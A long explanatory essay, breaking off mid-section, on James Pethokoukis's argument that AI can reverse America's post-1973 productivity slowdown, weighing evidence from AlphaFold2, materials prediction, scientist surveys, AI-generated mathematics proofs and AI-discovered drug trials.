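# James Pethokoukis on AI for scientific discovery and the abundance agenda

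## Who Pethokoukis is and why he thinks progress slowed

James Pethokoukis is an American economic commentator and a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington. He argues that technological progress in the United States has been disappointing for half a century, and that Americans themselves caused much of the problem. He thinks artificial intelligence gives them a chance to end it, if enough people on the left and the right agree to let inventors and builders do their work. His hopes for AI depend on his account of what went wrong around 1973.

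Pethokoukis came to economics through journalism. He studied history and politics at Northwestern University, completing a concentration in Soviet politics in 1989, and later covered technology stocks for Investor's Business Daily as the internet boom began. He then worked at US News & World Report and Reuters before AEI recruited him in 2011. He gave this account to Brink Lindsey in *How to create the sci-fi world we were promised, with James Pethokoukis* (2024), a podcast from the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank. He now holds AEI's DeWitt Wallace Chair, edits its AEIdeas blog and contributes to CNBC, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *James Pethokoukis*. Most of his writing on AI and growth appears in his newsletter, *Faster, Please!*, whose companion podcast reached its 110th episode in October 2026.

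His book, *The Conservative Futurist: How to Create the Sci-Fi World We Were Promised*, came out in 2023. He began it in the summer of 2020 as a lament, with the working title *Lost Future*. While he was writing, SpaceX carried people into orbit, gene-editing treatments moved towards approval and OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said in a podcast interview with ITIF (2024), a technology-policy think tank, that AI did the most to make the book hopeful.

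### Up Wing and Down Wing

Pethokoukis sorts people by their attitude to the future, using two terms he defines in the newsletter essay *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*. Up Wing people want rapid growth and new technology, accept calculated risks to get them, and expect them to solve large problems. Down Wing people dwell on the dangers and limits of innovation and would rather be safe than sorry. Pethokoukis borrowed the terms from a writer of the early 1970s who renamed himself FM-2030. FM-2030 was a transhumanist, someone who wants technology to carry people beyond their biological limits, but Pethokoukis did not adopt that view.

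His own positions show that the label doesn't follow party lines. Lindsey listed some of them to him: double government research spending, admit more immigrants, build denser cities, and perhaps add wage subsidies or a basic income. Pethokoukis still calls himself a conservative. He answered that he wants to conserve an inheritance of individual rights and open markets, and has no wish to restore the America of 1955. He also conceded that people who think as he does are not "legion on the right".

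The term "Up Wing" doesn't specify who should direct progress. In a 2025 conversation with Pethokoukis, summarised in Personal Learnings' digest of *Faster, Please!*, the writer Virginia Postrel distinguished technocrats, who would direct progress from the top, from dynamists, who trust prices and decentralised decisions. Both groups count as Up Wing, but they disagree about a great deal. The same disagreement came up earlier, on 21 May 2024, when Pethokoukis appeared on The Ezra Klein Show's *A Conservative Futurist and a Supply-Side Liberal Walk Into a Podcast …* (2024). Ezra Klein, a liberal New York Times columnist then working on the book that became *Abundance*, asked him to name five technologies that the government should speed up. Pethokoukis did not want officials picking winners. Klein called that a dodge, since somebody has to decide where research money goes, and Pethokoukis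 eventually named nuclear fusion and energy research in general.

### The slowdown of 1973

Labour productivity is the value of what an average hour of work produces, and over the long run it largely determines how fast living standards can rise. In the United States it grew by about 3.0 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, according to Dean Baker's *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (2026). Baker is an economist who doubts that AI will bring a boom, so optimists and sceptics share this starting point. Productivity grew at 3.0 per cent again from 1995 to 2005, and then at only 1.3 per cent a year up to 2019, when Baker made the comparison. Output per hour doubles in about 23 years at 3.0 per cent growth, but takes about 54 years at 1.3 per cent.

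Pethokoukis calls the slowdown that began in 1973 the Great Downshift. He told The Ezra Klein Show that without it the American economy might be two or three times its present size, and the median family might earn $150,000 a year instead of $80,000. Baker's figures support roughly a doubling at most. If productivity growth was as slow from 1973 to 1995 as it was after 2005, some forty years at 1.7 percentage points below the postwar pace would leave output per hour at about half of what it would have been. Tripling would require a wider gap. The income figure also assumes that the median family's pay would have kept up with productivity, which economists dispute.

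Growth has recently picked up again. In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution* (2026), Pethokoukis accepted a Federal Reserve paper's conclusion that AI has so far contributed little or nothing to the upturn, though he expects that to change.

### Money for research

Pethokoukis told The Ezra Klein Show that the United States made two "screamingly obvious" mistakes in the period. It stopped paying for science as it had in the 1960s, and it began to regulate "as if regulation would have no impact on innovation".

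Research spending surged in the 1960s largely because of the race to the Moon, and interest faded once the United States had won. Washington still spends heavily on research, but much less as a share of the economy than it did then. Pethokoukis connects this decline with a paper by the Yale economist Ray Fair, who noticed that American infrastructure spending fell relative to the economy from around 1970, just as the federal budget moved towards persistent deficits. Fair wondered whether the country had become less concerned with its future, and Pethokoukis says this question helped prompt his book.

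A cut in research money hurts more if each discovery also costs more than the last. Economists study this through research productivity, the technological progress that a given amount of research effort yields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an identity common to many growth models:

growth rate = number of effective researchers × research productivity

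Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, so the left side of the equation stayed roughly constant. But by the time of the study, keeping it up took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips must therefore have fallen to less than one eighteenth of its starting level, a decline of 6 or 7 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues also found declines across the other industries, products and firms they examined. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up that applied the same method outside the United States.

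In *AI's Early Impact on Science Productivity* (2026), Pethokoukis calls falling research productivity "a possible explanation, at least a partial one", for the long slowdown.

Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose substantially while its yield fell. That fits a little awkwardly with Pethokoukis's complaint about federal budgets. Companies did more research after 1973 as the government's share shrank, so Americans as a whole did not do less. His complaint therefore has to be about the kind of research. Public money pays for basic science that no firm would fund because nobody can foresee its use. Pethokoukis gives the example of relativity, without which satellite navigation would not work.

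Klein doubted that more money would buy proportionately more science. SpaceX had advanced rocketry faster than NASA on a smaller research budget, and Klein thought federal agencies had learned to avoid any grant that might embarrass them. Republicans had held angry hearings over Solyndra, a solar company that failed after receiving a federal loan. Pethokoukis replied that SpaceX had built on NASA's earlier work. He would pair new money with reforms to how agencies award it, and he admitted that nobody can be sure of the return before trying.

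### Rules, and the countries without them

Congress passed most of the major American environmental laws around 1970, with support from both parties and from President Nixon. One of them, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), requires environmental review of major federal actions. Pethokoukis does not think the lawmakers foresaw that the act would one day make a wind-turbine factory hard to build. They assumed the economy was growing fast enough to absorb the cost. He cites as early signs of trouble the delays to the Alaska oil pipeline and a Tennessee dam that stalled over a tiny fish, the snail darter. Nixon had also spoken of a thousand nuclear reactors from coast to coast, and Pethokoukis thinks the new rules made that unattainable.

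Klein agreed on The Ezra Klein Show that these laws made building harder, but he did not accept that they explain the productivity slowdown. He argued that if American policy had forgone trillions of dollars in gains, some other rich country should have captured them in the fifty years since, and none did. France took nuclear power much further than the United States and still has no electricity "too cheap to meter", and Japan and Germany each looked for a time like the country of the future and then fell back.

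Pethokoukis answered that research became harder and more expensive everywhere, and that each country added errors of its own. That is plausible, but the more of the slowdown a shared cause explains, the less American law can explain. The dates also fit a regulatory explanation poorly. Productivity growth slowed only about three years after NEPA took effect, and it returned to 3.0 per cent for a decade after 1995 with the same statutes in force. Regulation seems to explain why homes, reactors and power lines became scarce better than it explains why the whole economy slowed. Pethokoukis points out that Washington largely left the internet alone in the 1990s, and he offers that restraint as the model for AI.

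Klein offered another explanation, which could hold across countries. He argued that people become cautious once they have enough, and that many of them disliked what the boom had built. He played a 1964 speech in which President Johnson warned of "an ugly America" of overcrowded parks and vanishing green fields. Pethokoukis treated beauty as a matter of personal taste. He also said that fast growth makes people more confident and more willing to take risks. But Klein pointed out that the rules of the 1970s came at the end of a long boom, and Pethokoukis could only hope that people had since learned the downsides of caution. This is Klein's most important objection to the programme as a whole, because if prosperity itself leads to restrictions, a boom driven by AI would eventually lead to them too.

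### Images of the future

Pethokoukis thinks overcoming caution is partly a matter of culture, because people will put up with disruption only if they can picture a future that makes it worthwhile. Since about 1970, he thinks, Hollywood has mostly shown them disasters. In *Another Sequel to the “Blade Runny” Fallacy About Inequality and Technological Progress* (2026), an AEI post of 6 November, he quotes the futurist Herman Kahn, who wrote in the 1970s that perhaps the most important step towards abundance would be to replace the "depressing images that now prevail" with "reasonably accurate positive images of the future". Ricochet's *Does Techno-Optimism Have a Place in US politics?* recounts that Kahn had made his name as a theorist of nuclear war and partly inspired Dr. Strangelove.

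The fallacy in the title takes its name from *Blade Runner*. In that film and in *Elysium*, a small elite enjoys advanced technology while everyone else lives in squalor. Cataneo and Pethokoukis (2024) write in *Why You Shouldn't Worry Too Much About US Wealth Inequality* that sceptics of faster growth often seem to have such a world in mind. In *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’* (2026), Pethokoukis extends the complaint to AI and regrets that Americans think of the murderous Skynet from the *Terminator* films before they think of Data, the amiable android from *Star Trek*. He also attributes the gloom to very slow growth, which leads people to treat the economy as fixed in size and conclude that a billionaire's or an immigrant's gain must be their loss.

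His most concrete evidence that such images slow progress comes from nanotechnology. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* magazine that tiny self-replicating machines might run out of control and smother the planet. The federal nanotechnology programme that began the same year never pursued molecular manufacturing, the assembly of almost any product by such machines, and Pethokoukis suggests that fears like Joy's were "possibly" the reason. He is right to hedge, because molecular manufacturing may simply have been too difficult, and one programme is weak evidence for a claim about a whole culture. Bleak films were also made at the height of the optimism he would like to revive, such as *The Matrix* in 1999.

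The technology writer Dan Wang shares Pethokoukis's suspicion that the effect is real. *Definite optimism as human capital* argues that economists may overrate policies, which they can observe easily, and neglect the role of a clear vision of the future in long-run growth. Wang asks only that the vision be definite, while Pethokoukis also wants it to be cheerful. He wants to bring back world's fairs, and he has proposed a "Genesis Clock" that would count down to a new dawn of prosperity, as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' Doomsday Clock counts down to midnight.

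### Rival explanations

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon attributes hardly any of the slowdown to mistakes. His explanation is based on general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and prompt further inventions. Electricity, the standard example, powered factories and then homes, and each new use opened a market for new machines. The late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries produced several such technologies close together, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and plastics. As Lindsey summarises the argument, the decades since have had only one, information technology. By the 1970s almost everything that could use an engine had one. On this view, governments can fund science, but no reform can determine when the next technology like electricity will arrive. Pethokoukis accepts much of this, which is why AI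 matters so much to him. He thinks it may be the next general-purpose technology, and one that also helps scientists make discoveries.

Tyler Cowen, the economist who popularised the phrase "the Great Stagnation", also thinks progress slowed mainly because the easy gains from combining fossil fuels with powerful machines ran out. He made this argument at a 2023 AEI forum on metascience, the study of how science is organised and funded, and said that more regulation, the 1973 energy shock and the retreat from nuclear power made matters worse. He also described a cause he thinks others neglect. Until the 1930s Germany and its neighbours had by far the most productive scientific culture in the world, and within 10 to 15 years Nazism, the war and the Holocaust destroyed it. Some of the scientists reached America and Britain, but Cowen argues that the world felt the loss decades later, because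 "the fruits of science take a long time". *My science remarks at the AEI metascience forum*, on Marginal Revolution, reproduces the passage.

No policy can undo that loss, and the long delay makes Cowen's theory hard to test. The delay is also a problem for Pethokoukis's argument. If science takes decades to pay off, cuts to research budgets in the late 1960s could not have slowed the economy by 1973 and could only have helped keep it slow. Pethokoukis partly concedes this. He told Lindsey that the deep question is less why the downshift happened than why it lasted so long. Cowen is hopeful about policy. He thinks better-run science can end the stagnation, though he does not believe badly run science caused it. Inventions such as mRNA vaccines and ChatGPT had to overcome harder problems and heavier regulation than their predecessors did, and he takes their arrival as a sign that more will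 follow.

A Census Bureau working paper, *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which Pethokoukis discussed in his newsletter in May 2025, challenges the premise that discovery is the problem. According to Personal Learnings, the paper shows patents per research dollar rising, while firms since about 2000 have become much worse at turning inventions into growth. Patents are a rough measure of ideas, since a firm can file more of them without inventing more. But if the finding holds, the obstacle comes after invention, in weak competition, slow adoption or regulation. Pethokoukis concluded that research funding should be paired with deregulation and more competition. The finding would also complicate his hopes for AI, because faster discovery would not remove that obstacle.

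## Whether AI makes research more productive: AlphaFold, materials and mathematics

In his AEI post of 16 September 2026, Pethokoukis started from the fall in research productivity. He hopes AI will make some research tasks cheaper. Scientists could then finish more projects on the same budget and make more discoveries, which firms would turn into growth. In the equation Bloom and colleagues use, AI would raise research productivity, so the economy could grow faster without more researchers. In his newsletter of 7 May 2026, as Personal Learnings summarises it, he suggests that AI could be an "innovation in the method of invention".

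All this assumes that discovery has become expensive because the science is hard. Ritter notes in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (2026) that many economists think so, but that the White House science office appears to blame the way funding agencies and universities work. AI can plausibly help with hard science, but it is less obvious how it would fix a badly run grant agency.

### What a cheaper task is worth

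According to Personal Learnings, Michael Chui of the consultancy McKinsey told Pethokoukis in July 2025 that AI can propose more candidates, and more varied ones, for a new product. It can also, he said, replace slow physical simulations with "surrogate models", which are neural networks trained on earlier simulations to estimate the result of a new one in a fraction of the time. Chui thought AI might double the output of research and development in some industries. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, in *AI in Science*, likewise treat AI as a tool for searching huge numbers of combinations. They distinguish biology, which has plenty of data, from parts of physics where researchers have few anomalies to learn from, and rate AI more highly as an aid to design than as a source of questions.

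The value of a cheaper task depends on the tasks that remain. Suppose the stages of a project follow one another, AI affects a share *s* of the total time, and it does that part *k* times faster. Then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole project goes just under twice as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could only double the project's speed, because the other half would take as long as before. Good predictions can get around this limit by sparing scientists experiments that would have failed, which shrinks the slow half as well.

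In February 2026, according to Personal Learnings, Pethokoukis cited the economist Charles Jones's idea that the narrowest pipe limits the flow through the whole system. He gave it as a reason not to expect an instant take-off. AlphaFold2 offers the best evidence so far of how much such bottlenecks limit research in practice.

### AlphaFold2 and the neglected proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines what the protein can bind to and so what it does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, and databases hold hundreds of millions of these sequences. Finding the shape is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, for example, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and reconstruct the shape from how the rays scatter. One structure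 can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, 2026). In about fifty years, researchers had published some 130,000 unique structures, covering less than 0.1 per cent of known sequences.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on those structures and on the sequences of related proteins from many species. The related sequences contain clues to a protein's shape because two positions that touch in the folded protein tend to mutate together. In late 2020 the system's predictions came close to experimental accuracy, which surprised most of the field, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) ranked it as the biggest AI breakthrough in science to date. By August 2026 DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team because the system had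 largely done what they built it to do, as Randolph reported in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. AlphaFold2 succeeded only because laboratories had spent half a century putting their results in a public database, which supports Pethokoukis's complaint about research budgets at least as much as it supports his hopes for AI.

For economists the release was close to an experiment. In July 2021 biologists gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures almost overnight. A protein whose structure was already known gained little from this, while a protein without one gained a great deal. Hill and Stein therefore compared the two groups before and after the release, using about 570,000 well-documented proteins, of which only 8 per cent had an experimental structure beforehand:

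effect = change in research on proteins without a known structure − change in research on proteins with one

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the pandemic or a change in total funding. The comparison is valid only if research on the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AlphaFold2.

Basic research on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to proteins that had already been solved. The effect grew with time and exceeded 35 per cent by 2024, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Papers on the previously unsolved proteins were also more likely to cite the main AlphaFold publications, which makes it more plausible that AlphaFold's predictions caused the rise.

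More surprisingly, researchers went on solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate, even though AlphaFold2 had seemed about to replace that work, and top journals went on publishing the results. Researchers used the predictions to make the experiments easier. An X-ray detector records the brightness of the scattered rays but not their phase, the alignment of their waves, so researchers need a rough model of the protein to start calculating its structure. They used to take that model from a similar protein whose structure was already known. For proteins with no such relative, the use of a starting model rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold2's release, and by the end of 2024 more than half of these structures relied on a model from AlphaFold2.

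Pethokoukis had told a similar story about radiologists in May 2025. According to Personal Learnings, he pointed out that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more of them than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make them obsolete within five years. But continued experiments are not necessarily a good sign. Hill and Stein warn that specialists, many with tenure, may prefer the work they trained for. If so, some are spending $100,000 to confirm what a computer could have predicted for almost nothing. Economists also disagree about whether experimenters have changed which proteins they study. Hill and Stein found little sign that researchers had moved towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly, but a 2026 paper by Qian, which they cite, found researchers leaving the well-predicted ones.

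A larger problem with using this study to support Pethokoukis is that it measures where research went, while his argument depends on whether there was more of it. Suppose biologists publish 100 papers a year on solved proteins and 100 on unsolved ones. If ten papers then move from the solved group to the unsolved one, the unsolved group has 110 and the solved group 90, a relative rise of 22 per cent with no increase in the total. The shift may still be very useful, since biologists probably learn more from the first paper on an obscure protein than from the five-hundredth on a famous one, but it isn't the same as a rise in research productivity. Innovation Growth Lab (2025), in its own study of AlphaFold2, notes that robust evidence of AI's effects on science as a whole is still limited.

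AlphaFold2 may be unusual in drawing scientists towards neglected subjects. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also treat its release as a case of AI redirecting a field's attention. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024), which covers 67.9 million papers in six fields, reports a different pattern across science as a whole. Scientists who used AI published 67 per cent more papers than those who did not and received about three times as many citations, but the range of topics narrowed because AI sped up work in areas that already had plenty of data. The 67 per cent difference is not a reliable measure of AI's effect, since ambitious scientists probably adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing is easier to believe. AlphaFold2 avoided it because DeepMind published predictions for obscure proteins as readily as for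 famous ones, and few other tools cover their subject so evenly.

None of this had yet reached medicine. Hill and Stein found no clear rise in early laboratory tests of possible drugs against the newly predicted proteins, although their data are noisy and omit much of companies' private work. Pethokoukis conceded much the same in his newsletter of 7 May 2026, noting that drug development is still very slow despite AlphaFold.

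### Materials that exist only on paper

Batteries, solar cells and computer chips all depend on crystals with particular properties, and chemists have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A computer can propose new candidates, for instance by swapping elements in a known crystal. It then estimates whether each candidate is stable, meaning that its atoms would not release energy by rearranging into other compounds. Calculating this from quantum mechanics is slow. A neural network trained on earlier calculations can estimate it quickly, so researchers can save the slow method for the most promising candidates.

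Google DeepMind (2023) used a system called GNoME to predict which materials would be stable, and offered 380,000 of them to the Materials Project, an open database with more than 400,000 registered users. Berkeley Lab (2023), which processes most of the database's information, called this the largest addition of stability data from any group since the project began.

DeepMind also reported that outside laboratories had made 736 of GNoME's structures. Because those laboratories worked without GNoME's help, their results are good evidence that its predictions are sound, but no evidence that it sped up anyone's research.

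A stable crystal may be impossible to make by any known recipe, since the ingredients can settle into some other compound first. It may also be useless or too expensive to manufacture. Finding out requires heating powders and measuring what comes out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating Materials Science with AI and Robotics* describes that work as proceeding at much the same pace as half a century ago, by hand and in small academic laboratories. A laboratory that made and tested one new material every day would need more than a thousand years to get through GNoME's list. The Federation proposes robotic laboratories that run experiments automatically, which would speed up this work directly in a way that more predictions can't. A Berkeley team working with DeepMind has shown how predictions like GNoME's can guide such a laboratory.

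For a few months economists seemed to have strong evidence that AI could speed up the whole process. The debate had lacked a randomised trial that followed discoveries through to products, and *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) appeared to provide one. It described a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 of its scientists in random order. Those with the tool reportedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product innovations. The best scientists reportedly almost doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

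Then MIT, where Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student, recommended withdrawing the paper. The online repository arXiv removed it, citing "concerns about the validity of the data", as The Atlantic noted in a correction to its own coverage. Because the data are in doubt, the 44 per cent figure is not evidence that AI helps materials scientists or that it fails to, and this part of the argument lacks a good trial to support it.

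### Seven hours a week

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and the MIT group FutureTech that has the same title as the paper by Agrawal and his co-authors. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost seven hours a week and said they put most of that time into more research.

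If a scientist works 50 hours a week and spends all seven saved hours on equally productive research, work that took 50 hours now takes 43, so output rises by about a sixth. That is a large gain from a tool that costs little. But research productivity in computer chips fell by 6 or 7 per cent a year for decades, and a single gain of this size would offset little more than two years of that decline. To reverse the trend, AI would have to produce new savings this large every few years. It may do so, given how quickly the models are improving, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether it will. The seven hours is also the scientists' own estimate, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

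The scientists in the survey also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to verify what AI produces. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, pointed out that AI was helping much less at the laboratory bench. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found a similar pattern in OpenAI's data on its own users. In more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of requests, the scientist came back to ask for clarification, checks or revisions. In a survey, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers and were unlikely to be sceptics.

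More capable systems could make the backlog worse. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, built a system called Robin that identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness, doing in hours the reading and analysis that usually take a team weeks or months. Early users of its successor, Kosmos, estimated that it did six months of research in a day. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes both and argues that they don't ease the real bottlenecks, such as laboratory work. *Could AI slow science?* adds the worry that AI will produce more papers without more progress, since somebody has to read and check them too. A longer list of hypotheses is still worth having if AI can also rank them well, so that the few tested in the laboratory are better than the ones scientists would have picked unaided, but none of these surveys measured whether they are.

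### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Results have come much faster in mathematics, which needs no crystals or cell cultures and where a computer can do much of the checking. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) was still searching some 70,000 papers, mathematics among them, for an "explosion" of new research in any field. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. A chemist could not work with that failure rate, but a failed attempt at a proof uses only some computing time.

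About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer verify the proof, according to the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to write proofs in this form. The author spells out every step in a language such as Lean so that a small program can check it against the rules of logic. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend by the theorem, but nobody has to follow the whole argument to know that it is correct. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that such a program catches.

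On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Claude found a counterexample, and a formal version of the argument passed computer checks.

These results bear on a disagreement about whether AI can have important ideas or can only help people work through their own. In *A conversation with Claude*, the economics writer Noah Smith published an exchange that began with materials science and moved on to which sciences AI might accelerate most. In Claude's answers, humans kept a lasting edge in creativity and invention, while Smith was more optimistic about AI. The autumn's proofs support Smith's view, because constructing a counterexample that specialists had failed to find for decades takes invention by any ordinary standard. But people chose the problems,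 and knowing which ones to choose is a large part of science.

AI research resembles mathematics in that much of it consists of writing and running code. The economist Tom Davidson told Pethokoukis in November 2025 that improved AI could speed up the search for better AI without waiting for new chips or factories. According to Personal Learnings, he gave even odds that a company would fully automate an AI laboratory within a decade, and thought that economic growth might then exceed 30 per cent a year. That would extend the progress in mathematics to a field with far more commercial value. But Davidson's growth figure covers the whole economy, most of which makes physical things, and it requires robots and factories to multiply about as easily as software.

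### From discoveries to growth

Faster mathematics by itself will do little for American wages in the near future. Pure mathematics sometimes proves enormously useful, but often generations later. Testing is slow in the sciences that lead more directly to new products, such as biology and materials research.

Pethokoukis expects results to take time. He argued in *Productivity paradox* (2025) that the negligible effect of chatbots on productivity so far should encourage optimists, because important technologies usually start this way. Firms spend years reorganising around a new technology before the gains appear in the statistics, as they did with electricity. He may well be right about the pattern, but the missing gains aren't evidence for his view, because a technology that never raises productivity would produce the same data at this stage.

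Software is a useful test because programmers can check much of their work by running it and firms can sell the result at once. In June 2026 Pethokoukis discussed a paper on the difference between writing code and shipping it. According to a summary by Personal Learnings, AI greatly increased what programmers produced, but most of the gain did not reach finished products. He concluded that the main obstacle had shifted from the intelligence of the models to the ability of organisations to use them. The Census Bureau paper had also placed the obstacle between the invention and the product, using data from well before ChatGPT.

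## Whether AI can reverse the rising cost of new drugs

The path from invention to product is unusually long and expensive in medicine. Leaders of AI companies often promise that AI will cure cancer. In *Must AI cure cancer?* (2026), an essay for his newsletter, Pethokoukis rejects that as the test of AI's worth. He doesn't think the hope is foolish, since AI can screen billions of molecules and find patterns in genetic and imaging data that no human team could combine. But he thinks a quick cure is too much to demand and would celebrate a steady reversal of Eroom's Law, the trend of new drugs becoming more expensive to develop.

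Eroom's law is named after "Moore" spelled backwards, because drugs have become more expensive to develop while computing has become cheaper. The cost of a new medicine has roughly doubled every nine years, or risen 8 per cent a year. Jack Scannell, who coined the term, points out that genomics, automated screening and other important advances did not obviously improve the industry's overall productivity (Shaywitz, *AI in Drug R&D*, 2026). The test Pethokoukis proposes is therefore harder to pass than it sounds.

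Eroom's Law also measures only how cheaply drugs reach the market, not how much good they do. A cure for pancreatic cancer and a tenth pill for psoriasis each count as one drug. Companies already concentrate on familiar targets, the molecules in the body that drugs act on. Shaywitz cites an analysis by Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, showing that about a quarter of the drug-target pairings under development in 2024 involved just 37 targets. AI could in principle reverse Eroom's Law by helping companies make near-copies of existing drugs, but that is not what Pethokoukis has in mind.

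### Where the money goes

Researchers start with a target, usually a protein that plays a part in a disease. They look for a molecule that acts on it and test the most promising ones in cells and animals. The survivors enter human trials, which have three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the typical figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator:

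- **Phase 1** checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. About 70 per cent of drugs move on.
- **Phase 2** looks for signs that the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. About 33 per cent move on.
- **Phase 3** compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients, over one to four years. Some 25 to 30 per cent move on.

Multiplying the three rates gives an overall success rate of 6 or 7 per cent. Pethokoukis says a new drug costs more than $2 billion and takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Most of that money pays for failures, because a company has to recover the cost of every candidate from the few it can sell. The cost is still rising. Kulkarni's *Quantifying the ROI* cites a Deloitte estimate that the 20 largest companies spent an average of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025, a fifth more than the year before.

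### The Goldman Sachs figures

Pethokoukis takes his evidence from *Byte-ology*, a Goldman Sachs report on about 100 drug candidates that companies discovered, designed or selected with the help of AI. Goldman puts their overall success rate at about 10 per cent, compared with roughly 6 per cent historically. It estimates that AI could bring drugs to market about three years sooner and cut development costs by 25 to 30 per cent. It values the benefit to the industry over ten years at anywhere from $80 billion to $400 billion, depending on the assumptions.

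As an investment bank, Goldman can earn fees when drug and technology companies raise money. Analysts from its healthcare and technology teams have contributed to its *Byte-ology* research, according to Goldman Sachs' *How artificial intelligence is accelerating innovation in healthcare*. In a passage Pethokoukis quotes, the analysts say investors increasingly ask what society will get for all the spending on AI. This is a reason to compare the figures with other research, though it doesn't make them wrong.

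Goldman presumably reached the 10 per cent by estimating a pass rate for each phase and multiplying them. It can't have counted approvals, because the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Pethokoukis does not say how many of the candidates had finished Phase 3, but a newer count suggests that hardly any had. In a conference abstract, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, Haque and Sai-Palm found that 117 drugs from 63 companies had entered human trials by December 2025. Of these, 60 had completed Phase 1 and only eight had completed Phase 2, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). With so few drugs through Phase 2, Goldman must have largely assumed the success rate for Phase 3, the most expensive phase.

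The evidence is strongest for Phase 1. The review *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 AI-designed molecules had completed it by the end of 2023 and 21 had succeeded, or 88 per cent, compared with a historical 40 to 65 per cent. With a sample of 24, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 95 per cent, and the bottom of that range is no better than the FDA's figure for all drugs. More recently, Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reported a 75 per cent success rate for AI-enabled programmes at small companies, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI.

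Some of this advantage may come from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* notes that most AI-derived drugs address well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. Goldman also counts existing drugs for which AI found a new use, and those have usually passed safety tests already.

Pethokoukis reports that AI-developed drugs do better in Phase 2 as well, but other sources don't support this. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a success rate of about 40 per cent, close to the historical norm, and offers a plausible reason. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule, which AI can design well. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and a well-designed molecule won't help them if the idea about the disease is wrong. The disagreement may partly come from the choice of baseline, since 40 per cent is close to the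 average in academic reviews but above the FDA's 33 per cent. Roland avoids that problem by comparing similar companies, and finds no difference in Phase 2. Even this result mildly favours Pethokoukis, because if AI had only helped weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them would have failed in Phase 2.

Kulkarni reports that the success rate from Phase 1 onwards fell from 10 per cent to 6.7 per cent over the decade to 2024. Even a rate of 10 per cent would therefore only return the industry to where it was at the start of that decade.

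Two drugs will soon provide better evidence. One is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug on which the FDA should decide early in 2027. It beat a rival from Bristol Myers Squibb in a direct comparison, as Gardner reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). But Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people in the industry dispute whether it counts as an AI drug.

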